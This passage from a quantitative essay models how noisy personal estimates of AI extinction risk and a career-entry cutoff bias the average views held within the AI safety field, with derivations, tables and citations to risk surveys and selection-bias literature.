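Suppose the noise grows while the cutoff stays fixed. The bias, B = σλ(z), then changes for two reasons. Everyone's error gets larger, which raises the entrants' average. Who enters the field also changes, because z = (c − θ)/σ moves toward zero. If the cutoff is above the true value, larger errors carry new people over it. Their estimates are the lowest in the field and pull its average down, so it isn't obvious whether the bias rises or falls.

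### The bias always rises

Differentiating B with respect to σ settles the matter. We already have λ′ = λ(λ − z), and z changes at the rate −z/σ, so

dB/dσ = λ − zλ(λ − z) = λ(1 + z² − zλ).

Since λ is positive, the sign depends on the bracket.

If z is zero or negative, −zλ is zero or positive, so the bracket is at least 1. More noise here pushes some people at the bottom of the field below the cutoff, and their leaving raises the average too.

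If z is positive, the bracket is positive exactly when λ < z + 1/z. This is Gordon's upper bound on λ, so the bias rises in this case too.

A single proof also covers both cases. The bracket equals 1 − z(λ − z), which is the entrants' average squared distance above the cutoff, with distance measured in units of the noise. This average is positive because squared distances can't be negative and the entrants don't all sit exactly at the cutoff.

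The result does depend on normal errors. With a lumpier distribution, more noise can lower the bias.

### A cutoff above the true value

Put the cutoff 2 above the true value in log-odds, which is 28% if the true risk is 5%.

| σ | z | Entry share | Entry bias | Entrants' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.11 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 3.05 | 53% |
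| 4 | 0.5 | 31% | 4.56 | 83% |

From the first row to the last, the noise grows eightfold and the entry share nearly 10,000-fold, but the bias only slightly more than doubles. Whatever σ is, everyone who enters has overestimated the risk by at least 2, so at low noise the cutoff accounts for almost all of the bias. The noise mainly determines how many people overestimate it by that much.

When the noise is small, z is large and λ is close to z + 1/z. Multiplying by σ gives

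B ≈ (c − θ) + σ²/(c − θ).

At σ = 0.5 this gives 2.125, compared with the exact value of 2.113. Only the second term depends on the noise, and it is proportional to the variance. As σ falls to zero, that term disappears and the bias approaches c − θ, which is 2 here.

Nearly perfect judgement still leaves a large bias because the formula describes how wrong an entrant would have to be, however few people enter. With σ = 0.25, about one person in 1.6 quadrillion would enter in the model, so in practice the field would be empty.

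When the noise is large, z is close to zero. There λ is about 0.80 + 0.64z, so

B ≈ 0.80σ + 0.64(c − θ).

At σ = 4 this approximation gives a bias of 4.46, slightly below the exact 4.56. The bias now grows with the standard deviation rather than the variance, and each extra unit of σ adds about 0.80. As σ grows, the entry share approaches one half, because nearly everyone who overestimates the risk does so by more than 2, the distance from the truth to the cutoff.

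### A cutoff below the true value

Now put the cutoff 1 below the true value, at 1.9%. Only people who think the risk is very small stay out.

| σ | z | Entry share | Entry bias | Entrants' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −2 | 97.7% | 0.03 | 5.1% |
| 1 | −1 | 84% | 0.29 | 6.6% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 69% | 1.02 | 12.7% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 60% | 2.58 | 41% |

This time the field shrinks as the noise grows, but the bias still rises. We therefore can't infer from a growing field whether estimates have become noisier unless we know whether the cutoff is above or below the true risk.

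The bias also falls to zero as the noise does, because accurate estimates are above this cutoff and the whole pool enters. The high-noise formula still applies, with a negative c − θ, and gives a bias of 2.55 at σ = 4.

### Open entry and fixed places

With a fixed cutoff, everyone who is worried enough enters the field. Suppose instead that there are places for only 2.3% of the pool, and the people with the highest estimates get them. The entry share is then fixed, so z stays at 2 and B = 2.37σ, which makes the bias exactly proportional to the noise.

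| σ | Bias with the cutoff fixed at 28% | Entrants' average | Bias with places for 2.3% | Entrants' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 30% | 1.19 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.37 | 36% | 2.37 | 36% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 53% | 4.75 | 86% |
| 4 | 4.56 | 83% | 9.49 | 99.9% |

With fixed places, the cutoff has to rise as the estimates get noisier. At σ = 0.5 an estimate of 12.5% is enough to get in, and at σ = 2 it takes 74%. The higher cutoff keeps out the newcomers who hold the average down under open entry, where going from σ = 1 to σ = 2 would bring in seven times as many people.

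The open-entry case fits a field that anyone can join by starting work, for example because funding is easy to get or people can do useful research in their spare time. The fixed-places case fits a field short of jobs, but only if the most worried people get them. That could happen even if no employer asks applicants for their estimates, because people with higher estimates may apply more often, accept lower pay and keep trying after more rejections.

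If employers choose by skill instead, and skill is unrelated to a person's estimate, the entrants' average is the same as under open entry, however few jobs there are. Everyone above 28% applies, and the employers in effect pick at random with respect to estimates. A shortage of jobs therefore produces the larger biases in the table only if concern itself helps people get hired.

The number of posts may be fixed in one hiring round, but it has risen as the AI safety field has grown, so over several years the truth is probably somewhere between the two cases.

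We can't calculate the bias from the entry share alone, because it also depends on σ. Selection could produce the whole gap between Carey's two camps if 1.1% of the pool entered and σ = 1, or if 23% entered and σ = 2.

### Getting more evidence before deciding

People can reduce the noise by averaging k independent judgements before comparing the result with the cutoff. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of k errors has variance kσ² and their average has variance σ²/k. The standard deviation of the average is σ/√k, so averaging four judgements halves the noise.

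How much using four judgements reduces the bias depends on how people enter the field. The figures here start from σ = 1. If the cutoff equals the true value, the bias halves from 0.80 to 0.40, and the entrants' average falls from 10.5% to 7.3%. If a fixed 2.3% of the pool enters, the bias also halves, from 2.37 to 1.19. But if the cutoff is fixed at 28%, the bias falls only from 2.37 to 2.11.

In that last case, the extra evidence helps far more than the bias suggests. In a pool of 100,000, the number of entrants falls from about 2,300 to 3, because nearly everyone who would have changed career because of an overestimate now stays out. The average estimate among those three would still be 30%, so the average in a field is a bad measure of how accurately people in the pool judge the risk.

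The judgements have to be independent, though. If the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, four judgements reduce the noise to 0.79σ rather than 0.5σ, and adding more can never reduce it below 0.71σ. With fixed places, the bias would fall from 2.37 to 1.88 instead of 1.19.

Asking four chatbots runs into this problem, because all four may be repeating much the same opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction. It cautions that the answers "are not independent judgments" and probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts.

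Averaging four estimates by the same person has a similar limit. It reduces errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but not errors that come from the person's reading, training or temperament.

### How stable are stated estimates?

In 2021 Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Many of them commented that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change after more thought. Some answers depended heavily on how the respondent read the question. One person gave a 50% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their deployers wanted, but said the figure was more like 15% on a narrower reading, a difference of 1.73 in log-odds. Another gave 56%, but 38% if the question was meant literally.

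Those comments are people's predictions of how they would answer if asked again. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people twice. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and then answered questions and counterarguments for about 50 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The second time, 54 chose the same answer, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The average rose by about six percentage points.

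Most of that movement was presumably persuasion, which could add to σ only if it shifted people's estimates by different amounts. The six people who lowered their estimates after a talk arguing that the risk is high may reflect random variation, or they may have found the counterarguments convincing. The answer choices were ranges, mostly 15 or 20 points wide, so smaller changes wouldn't show up. The audience had chosen to come, and about half of those present aren't in the matched sample. The result shows that many people's stated estimates can change within an hour, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much estimates vary on their own.

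Differences in wording have had fairly small effects, at least on groups. AI Impacts runs a large survey of AI researchers, and in 2023 it randomly gave them one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version was about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control AI, and the third about the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% or 10% for each. The general version got 5%, as Kestin and Soares note, so one of the narrower versions got 10%. The general version's median should have been at least as high, since that version includes everything the narrower ones do. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

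The share of people above a given figure is more informative. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, depending on which of four questions they answered. On a normal curve, the gap between 38% and 51% is about a third of a standard deviation. If half of a pool answered the question that produced 38% and half answered the one that produced 51%, σ would rise by only about 1%.

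The next round of the survey, from December 2024, gave a similar result. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives an average answer of 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% over all three versions. Wording affected the timing estimates much more. The researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

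Different people answered each version, so these comparisons show how far the group moved but not how far any one person would have moved. Large individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

Changing the answer format had by far the largest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a drop of 13.6 in log-odds, which is more than three times the largest σ in the tables. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this result as proof that presentation can bias answers enormously.

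Putting a number like that into the model would be a mistake. The follow-up changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the drop. A researcher from the institute replied to the essay that the problem lay in measuring very low probabilities, and that this differs from the effects of question wording. AI Impacts adds that, to its knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. It also argues that if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates so much, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower numbers than the rest. In its survey, their numbers were similar or somewhat higher. That seems a good reason to doubt that experts would show an effect of this size, although it doesn't show that their estimates are stable.

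*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation, across questions about AI progress. The typical expert's own range is therefore about as wide as the spread between experts. But someone can be very unsure and still give the same central figure every time, so we can't infer from this how much of σ would change if the experts were asked on another day.

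### Passing errors and lasting errors

Surveys usually reach people some time after they enter the field, so it matters whether their errors last. Suppose everyone's error has a lasting part and a temporary part, each with variance 1, and the temporary part depends on the day or on the last thing they read. The total noise is σ = 1.41. With the cutoff at 28%, 7.9% of the pool enters. On the day they decide, the entrants' bias is 2.64 and their average estimate is 42%.

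A year later, the entrants' passing errors have been replaced by new passing errors that average zero. The lasting and passing errors had equal variance, so on average each accounted for half of the entrants' bias. The remaining bias is 1.32, and the average estimate in a survey would be 16%. With only the lasting errors, σ would have been 1 and the survey average would have been 36%.

So temporary noise raises the bias at entry but lowers the bias in a later survey, because it lets in many people whose usual estimate is below the cutoff. This assumes that entrants let their estimates drift back. Someone who changed careers because of a 40% estimate may be reluctant to revise it to 15%, and if everyone kept their entry estimates, the average in the later survey would still be 42%.

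## When some people judge better than others

So far, everyone in the pool has been equally good at judging the risk. Max Daniel, who made the noise argument in the discussion of Carlsmith's report, also considered the possibility that some people are better at it, for example because they predict AI catastrophes more accurately or notice warning signs sooner. If the risk is high, these people would enter AI safety early, as a "vanguard" whose beliefs are more accurate than the general population's. Lowering the field's estimates to correct for selection would then make them less accurate.

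### A precise group and a noisy group

Suppose half the pool is precise, with σ = 0.5, and the other half is noisy, with σ = 2. Both groups are right on average. If the true risk is 5%, about two-thirds of the precise group have estimates between 3% and 8%, while about two-thirds of the noisy group have estimates between 0.7% and 28%.

Now put the cutoff at 12.5%, which is 1 above the true value in log-odds. That is two standard deviations away for the precise group but only half of one for the noisy group, so 2.3% of the precise group and 30.9% of the noisy group enter. The precise entrants' bias is 1.19 and the noisy entrants' is 2.28. Weighting each by the number who enter gives the bias of the whole field:

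B = (0.023 × 1.19 + 0.309 × 2.28)/(0.023 + 0.309) ≈ 2.21.

If the cutoff stays at 12.5% but the true risk is 28%, the cutoff is 1 below the true value in log-odds, and most people in both groups enter the field.

| | True risk 5% | True risk 28% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the precise group that enters | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Share of the noisy group that enters | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Precise people as a share of entrants | 7% | 59% |
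| Entry bias | 2.21 | 0.44 |
| Entrants' average | 32% | 38% |
| Entrants' average squared error | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The average squared error of the whole pool is 2.1 in both columns. When the true risk is 28%, Daniel's suggestion is right, because most of the entrants are better judges and the entrants are more accurate on average than the pool. When the true risk is 5%, the noisy group makes up 93% of the entrants, and the entrants are much less accurate on average than the pool.

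Daniel had made his suggestion conditional on the risk being high. In the model, the risk has to exceed the cutoff, because precise people's estimates are close to the truth and most of them enter only if the true risk is above it. This makes the vanguard idea hard to use as evidence, since someone who trusts the field's high estimates because its members are a vanguard has already assumed that the risk is high. The estimates themselves don't help much to tell the two cases apart, because the entrants' average is 32% in one and 38% in the other.

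Precise entrants also can't outnumber noisy ones by more than two to one when the true risk is above the cutoff, because more than half of each group enters. When the true risk is below the cutoff, there is no limit on how far noisy entrants can outnumber precise ones. With a true risk of 5% and a cutoff of 28%, the ratio would be about 5,000 to one.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a model of hiring. An employer picks the candidates with the highest estimated quality, but the estimates for one group are noisier. Large errors give more of that group's members very high or very low estimates, so the group gets more than its share of the places when the employer takes fewer than half of all candidates, and less than its share when the employer takes more than half. The effect has the same direction as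 in the AI risk model, although candidates differ in true quality while the true risk is the same for everyone.

This counts against the vanguard idea, because AI safety employs far less than half of any plausible pool. If the model's other assumptions hold, a field that small must have a cutoff above the true risk, and people with noisier estimates must be over-represented in it.

### Mistakes inside and outside the field

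In both columns of the table, 2.3% of the precise group and 30.9% of the noisy group make the wrong choice by their own standard. If the true risk is 5%, they enter although it is below their cutoff, and if it is 28%, they stay out although it is above. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, measure the loss from such mistakes by weighting each one by the distance between the true value and the cutoff. They prove that this loss never falls when the noise grows. The distance is 1 in both columns, so the total loss is also the same in both.

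A survey of the field would include people who entered by mistake, though, and they raise its average, but it would miss people who stayed out by mistake. Outsiders therefore see less of the harm noise does to career choices when the risk is high, even though the harm is as great as when the risk is low.

Unequal noise can also create a gap between two groups within the field. When the true risk is 5%, the precise entrants average 15% and the noisy entrants 34%, although both groups are unbiased. If the two groups were engineers and philosophers, the gap alone would not show that one profession is more pessimistic. Lu and Smits warn against a similar inference about people who choose to take a treatment. If those who take it gain more in one group than in another, the groups may differ in what they stand to gain, in their noise, or in their thresholds.

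### People who notice sooner

Picking up warning signs early is a different advantage from having less noise. Suppose the true risk is 28% and half the pool has noticed the evidence for this, and its estimates average 28%. The other half hasn't noticed yet, and its estimates average 5%. Everyone has σ = 0.5, and the cutoff is again 12.5%.

About 98% of the people who noticed enter, and about 2% of the others do. The entrants' average estimate is 28%, which is correct, while the pool's average is 12.5%. The entrants are a vanguard in the full sense, and this doesn't require more than half the pool to enter. It happens because the people who haven't noticed share an error, which breaks the model's assumption that the pool is right on average.

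When few people have noticed the evidence, they are harder to identify within the field. If only 1% of the pool has noticed it, 3.2% of the pool enters, and about 70% of those entrants missed the evidence but happened to estimate a higher risk than the rest of their group. The field's average estimate is then 18%, so correcting it downward would move it further from the true 28%.

But a group of alarmists would produce the same numbers. If the true risk were 5% and half the pool had been persuaded by a mistaken book that it was 28%, the same people would enter with the same estimates. No survey of entrants or of the pool could distinguish the two cases. Someone would have to examine the warning signs or check how well each group had predicted other things.

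### The optimizer's curse

People who know their estimates are noisy can correct them before deciding whether to enter. The standard correction comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive.

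In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with that estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten equal options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

The paper also gave incorrect figures for three options with different true values. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it put the expected disappointment at 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in the simulation and replaced this figure with 0.54, which a direct calculation confirms. For options 2 apart, the corrected figure is 0.21, not 0.05. The figure of 0.85 for equal options was correct. The disappointment therefore shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but much more slowly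 than the paper suggested. The old figures still appear in other work, for example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Entering a field because an estimate exceeds a cutoff more closely resembles this than picking the highest of several estimates. Marks regards this overvaluation as the most general version of the problem.

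Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the person believed before making the estimate. This "disciplined skepticism", as they call it, lowers high estimates, and lowers them more when they are noisy.

According to *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, the curse affects the estimate rather than the choice. That is true when all the options have the same noise and prior, because discounting leaves their order unchanged. With a cutoff, discounting also changes the choice, because it moves some people's estimates below the cutoff.

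### Discounting before entry

Suppose that, before looking into the question, everyone treats the true value as drawn from a normal distribution in log-odds, centred at 5% with a standard deviation of 1. Log-odds here are measured from that centre, so 0 means 5%, 1 means 12.5% and 2 means 28%. Each person then forms a private estimate x with noise σ = 1.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value θ given x is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the probability of getting x if θ is true:

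e^(−θ²/2) × e^(−(x−θ)²/2), which is proportional to e^(−(θ − x/2)²).

This is a normal curve centred at x/2. The sensible estimate is therefore x/2, which gives the prior and the private estimate equal weight because they are equally reliable.

People enter if the discounted estimate exceeds 0.5, or 8%, which requires a private estimate above 1, or 12.5%. The outcome depends on the true risk.

| True risk | True value | Entry share | Entrants' average discounted estimate | As a probability | Error in log-odds |
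| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 16% | 0.76 | 10.1% | +0.76 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 11.5% | −0.10 |
| 28% | 2 | 84% | 1.14 | 14.2% | −0.86 |

Discounting does help in the first world. If people there had compared their undiscounted estimates with the same 8% cutoff, 31% would have entered, with an average estimate of 14%. With discounting, only 16% enter, but their average estimate is still double the true risk.

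### Right across worlds, wrong in each

Although the field's average is wrong in all three worlds, each entrant's discounted estimate is right on average across worlds. For example, everyone whose private estimate is exactly 1.4, in any possible world, discounts it to 0.7. The true value is higher than 0.7 for some of these people and lower for others, but it averages 0.7 across all of them, because Bayes' rule sets the discounted estimate equal to that average.

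The same holds for every other value of x. Since x alone determines who enters, the entrants are simply all the groups with x above 1 put together. Each group is right on average, so the entrants as a whole are too:

E[θ | x > 1] = E[E[θ | x] | x > 1] = E[x/2 | x > 1].

Both sides equal about 0.92. The average weights each world by its probability and by how many people enter the field in that world, so high-risk worlds get more weight than their probability alone would give them.

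But all the members of a real field live in the same world. For a fixed true value θ, the entrants' private estimates average θ + λ(1 − θ), and discounting halves this. Subtracting θ gives the field's error:

½λ(1 − θ) − ½θ.

The first term is the half of the entry bias that remains after discounting. The second is the error that discounting introduces by also removing half of any difference between the true value and the prior. In the low-risk world there is no such difference, so only the bias remains and the average is too high. In the high-risk world, discounting lowers the average by 1 and the remaining entry bias raises it by only 0.14, so the average is too low. The two terms cancel when the true risk is about 11%.

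An entrant accused of being selected for pessimism could therefore correctly reply that she has already allowed for the noise in her own judgment, but the field's average could still be twice the true risk.

The same happens in Smith and Winkler's example. All three options are worth exactly 0, so halving the highest estimate only reduces the average disappointment from 0.85 to 0.42. The remedy removes the disappointment only on average, over many decisions in which the true values follow the prior.

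Ben-Haim objects that the remedy needs probability distributions that the decision maker may be unable to obtain. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because nobody has a record of earlier cases from which to calculate how often such catastrophes happen. The choice of prior matters a good deal. If everyone's prior were centred on 12.5% instead of 5%, a private estimate above 5% would be enough for entry. In the world with a true risk of 5%, the share of people who enter would rise from 16% to 50%, and the field's average from 10.1% to 11.5%.

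### Discounting can create a vanguard

People who judge less accurately should discount their private estimates more. The fraction of a private estimate that a person should keep is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. This is 80% for the precise group (σ = 0.5) and 20% for the noisy group (σ = 2). To end up above 8% after discounting, a precise person needs a private estimate of 9%, while a noisy person needs 39%.

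Discounting changes who enters. If the true risk is 12.5%, 77% of the precise group enters, but only 23% of the noisy group does. Without discounting, 84% and 60% would enter. If the true risk is 8%, 28% of the pool enters, and 72% of the entrants are precise. So a field can consist mostly of precise people even when it takes in a minority of the pool.

Emelianov and colleagues found a similar reversal in hiring. An employer who knows how noisy each group's estimates are, and discounts them accordingly, hires a smaller share of the noisier group whenever there are places for fewer than half the candidates.

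The result depends on people knowing how noisy their own estimates are. Emelianov and colleagues call unequal noise "implicit variance" because decision makers are often unaware of it, and people with poor judgement may well be unaware of theirs. If the true risk is 5% and only the precise group discounts, 11% of that group enters, compared with 40% of the noisy group. The noisy group then makes up 79% of the field, up from 72% if nobody discounted.

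The prior also has to lie below the cutoff. A noisy person's discounted estimate stays close to the prior, so if the prior were well above the cutoff, nearly all the noisy people would enter.

### What the entry share reveals

With discounting, too, the size of the field is a better guide to the true risk than its average: across the three worlds with equal noise, the entry share rises from 16% to 84%, but the entrants' average only from 10.1% to 14.2%. For someone who knows the cutoff and the noise, rearranging the earlier formula for z gives the true value:

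θ = c − σΦ⁻¹(1 − q).

Here c is the cutoff for private estimates, before discounting. With c = 1 and σ = 1, an entry share of 16% implies a true value of 0, and a share of 50% implies a true value of 1.

*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) analyses this method for cases where each observation yields only a yes or a no. For instance, a business could estimate its clients' average income by asking each client only whether they earn more than a certain amount, then calculating the average from the share who say yes. With enough answers, the estimate gets as close to the true average as the business likes.

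The method loses some information. If the cutoff equals the true value, Kipnis and Duchi's formula gives an efficiency of 2/π, so yes-or-no answers from 100 people are about as informative as exact figures from 64. If the cutoff is two standard deviations away, the 100 answers are about as informative as 13 exact figures.

The rest of the information is in the estimates themselves, and the entrants' estimates contain surprisingly little of it. The table breaks down all the information that the pool's private estimates could provide about the true value, assuming the cutoff and the noise are known.

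| Entry share | From the entry share | From the entrants' estimates | From the stayers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3% | 13% | 0.3% | 87% |
| 16% | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 84% | 44% | 53% | 3% |

When 2.3% of the pool enters, the number of entrants is about 50 times as informative as their estimates, which are nearly all just above the cutoff. The estimates are more informative than the number of entrants only if more than about 81% of the pool enters. In a small field, a survey of people who stayed out would be more useful than either.

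Entrants could also use the entry share. Suppose the true risk is 5% and they learn that only 16% of the pool entered. Those who know the cutoff and the noise can work out that the risk is below the 8% that would justify entering, so they should leave.

Nobody knows the cutoff or the noise, and errors in either have a large effect. If the assumed cutoff is too high by 1, the calculated true value is also too high by 1, which can turn 5% into 12.5%. The noise matters more in a small field, because the formula multiplies σ by a larger number. Suppose 2.3% of the pool enters and the cutoff for private estimates is 28%. The true risk is then 5% if σ = 1, but 0.7% if σ = 2.

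## When the errors are not normal

People's errors about AI risk may not follow a bell curve. More people could be at the extremes, or the errors could form clusters, with most of the pool close to the truth and a few people very far from it. Some of the earlier results hold for any distribution of errors, while others require errors that are normal or close to it.

### A stricter cutoff under any distribution

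A higher cutoff never lowers the entrants' average estimate. Suppose the cutoff rises from 12.5% to 28%. Everyone who drops out has an estimate of at most 28%, and everyone who remains has one above 28%, so the departures raise the average. If nobody's estimate lies between the two cutoffs, the average stays the same. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as somebody remains and the average is finite.

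The entry share also limits the bias under any distribution. If the pool is right on average and the entrants are B too high, the stayers must be qB/(1 − q) too low. The gap between the two groups alone contributes this much to the pool's variance:

qB² + (1 − q)(qB/(1 − q))² = qB²/(1 − q).

If errors across the pool have mean zero and variance σ², and a fraction q of the pool enters with mean error B, then the variance between the mean errors of entrants and non-entrants is B²q/(1 − q). This can't exceed σ², so B is at most σ√((1 − q)/q). When half the pool enters, the limit is σ, compared with 0.80σ for normal errors. When 1.1% enters, the limit is 9.5σ, compared with 2.63σ for normal errors. The shape of the error distribution can therefore matter much more when only a small share of the pool enters.

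### Laplace and Student's t errors

Two common alternatives to the normal curve have more people at the extremes. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves placed back to back. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has even heavier tails, which shrink as an inverse power of the distance from the centre. The table gives the entry bias when each distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

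| Cutoff minus true value | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.71 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 4.60 |

If the true risk is 5%, the cutoff in the last row is 51%. The entrants' average estimate is then 58% with normal errors, 68% with Laplace errors and 84% with Student's t errors.

The order is reversed in the top row. When half the pool enters and the errors are symmetric, the bias equals the average size of an error. A heavy-tailed distribution has a few huge errors, so the rest must be mostly small to keep the standard deviation at 1, and the average size is lower.

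The Laplace column is easy to derive. The density of an error t is e^(−|t|/b)/(2b), and its variance is 2b², so b = σ/√2. For any a ≥ 0, the share of the pool with errors above a is e^(−a/b)/2. Of those people, the share with errors above a + u is

e^(−(a+u)/b)/e^(−a/b) = e^(−u/b).

Since a has cancelled, the entrants' distances above the cutoff follow the same exponential curve, with mean b, at every cutoff above the true value. The bias is therefore

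B = (c − θ) + σ/√2.

For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and σ = 1, integration gives a bias of

1/((1 + z²) arctan(1/z) − z) for z > 0.

*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) gives formulas of this kind for distributions including the normal, Laplace, logistic and generalised Student's t, for use in portfolio optimisation.

The overshoot explains the pattern in the table. From the first row to the last, it shrinks from 0.80 to 0.28 with normal errors, stays at 0.71 with Laplace errors, and grows from 0.64 to 1.60 with Student's t errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the average of a power-law error beyond a cutoff as (β − 1)/(β − 2) times the cutoff, where the density falls as t^(−β). Far from the centre, the density of this t distribution falls as t^(−4), so the entrants' average error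 approaches 1.5 times the distance from the truth to the cutoff. Raising a strict cutoff by 1 then raises the entrants' average by about 1.5, whereas with normal errors the increase is always less than 1.

Engineers call the overshoot the mean residual lifetime, because it is also the average time left for a component that has reached a given age. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) states that the overshoot never increases as the cutoff rises if the logarithm of the share above the cutoff is a concave function of the cutoff. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but Student's t errors don't.

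Whether entrants agree more closely than the whole pool also depends on the distribution of the errors. With the cutoff 2σ above the true value, the standard deviation of the entrants' estimates is 0.34σ for normal errors and 0.71σ for Laplace errors, but 1.92σ for Student's t errors, nearly twice that of the whole pool.

With heavier tails, a less selective cutoff can also explain a given gap. With σ = 1, selection produces the whole gap between Carey's two camps when 1.1% of the pool enters if the errors are normal, and when about 3.3% enters if they follow a Laplace or Student's t distribution.

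A survey of entrants could in principle show which kind of tail the pool has. Everyone above the cutoff has entered, so for any higher level u, the entrants above u are the same people as the pool's members above u. We can therefore calculate how far their estimates exceed u on average and repeat this for higher values of u. According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), an average that rises with u indicates a heavy tail, one that falls indicates a light tail, and one that stays constant indicates an exponential tail. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) adds that for many heavy-tailed distributions, plotting this average against u should give a nearly straight line at high levels. But few people would be left at those levels, and rounding would matter a great deal there, because 95% and 99% differ by 1.65 in log-odds.

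### When more noise lowers the bias

Lumpy errors can break the earlier rule that more noise raises the bias when the cutoff is fixed.

Suppose 45% of the pool has an error of +s and 45% an error of −s, while 5% has +3s and 5% has −3s. The errors average zero and their standard deviation is 1.34s, so the noise grows in proportion to s. Put the cutoff 2 above the true value. At s = 1, only the people with an error of +3 enter, and the bias is 3. At s = 2.1, the people with an error of +2.1 enter too, and they outnumber the extreme group by nine to one. The bias is then

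(0.45 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 6.3)/0.5 = 2.52.

The noise has more than doubled, but the bias has fallen. In between, the bias rises to 6 at s = 2, then drops to 2.4 as soon as the moderate group passes the cutoff. It doesn't reach 6 again until s = 5. If each lump were a narrow bell curve, the bias would still fall, but more gradually.

To find the general condition, write m(z) for the entrants' average error in units of the noise, which is λ(z) when the errors are normal. Since σ = (c − θ)/z, the bias is

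B = σm(z) = (c − θ) × m(z)/z.

With the cutoff fixed above the true value, more noise means a smaller z, so the bias always rises with the noise only if m(z)/z falls as z rises above 0. This ratio equals 1 + overshoot/z, with the overshoot in units of the noise, so it falls whenever the overshoot is constant or shrinking, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. The ratio also falls for Student's t errors, from 1.75 at z = 1 to 1.53 at z = 3, because their overshoot grows less than in proportion to z. It does not always fall for the lumpy errors, because their overshoot jumps from 0.2s to 2s when the cutoff passes the moderate group.

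When judgement is nearly perfect, so that the noise is close to zero, a cutoff 2 above the true value still leaves a bias close to 2 if the errors are normal or Laplace. With Student's t errors the bias is close to 3, because the ratio never falls below 1.5.

No distribution can produce the reversal if the cutoff is at or below the true value. More noise then raises z toward zero or leaves it at zero, so m(z) can't fall, and neither can the bias, σm(z). The reversal is also impossible with a fixed number of places, because the bias is then proportional to the noise whatever the shape of the distribution.

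### When the true quantity varies too

Researchers have studied tails most closely in a related problem, where people select items by a noisy score and the items' true values differ. An employer might hire the applicants with the highest test scores. A developer might have a language model write many answers and keep the one that scores highest on a reward model, a system trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Each score is a true value plus an error, and the question is whether strict selection picks items with high true values or just items with large errors.

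*A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) showed that stricter screening on unbiased scores can lower the average true value of the selected items. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) strengthened that result. The result is consistent with the rule that a higher cutoff never lowers the entrants' average estimate, because the rule is about the average score of the selected items, not their average true value.

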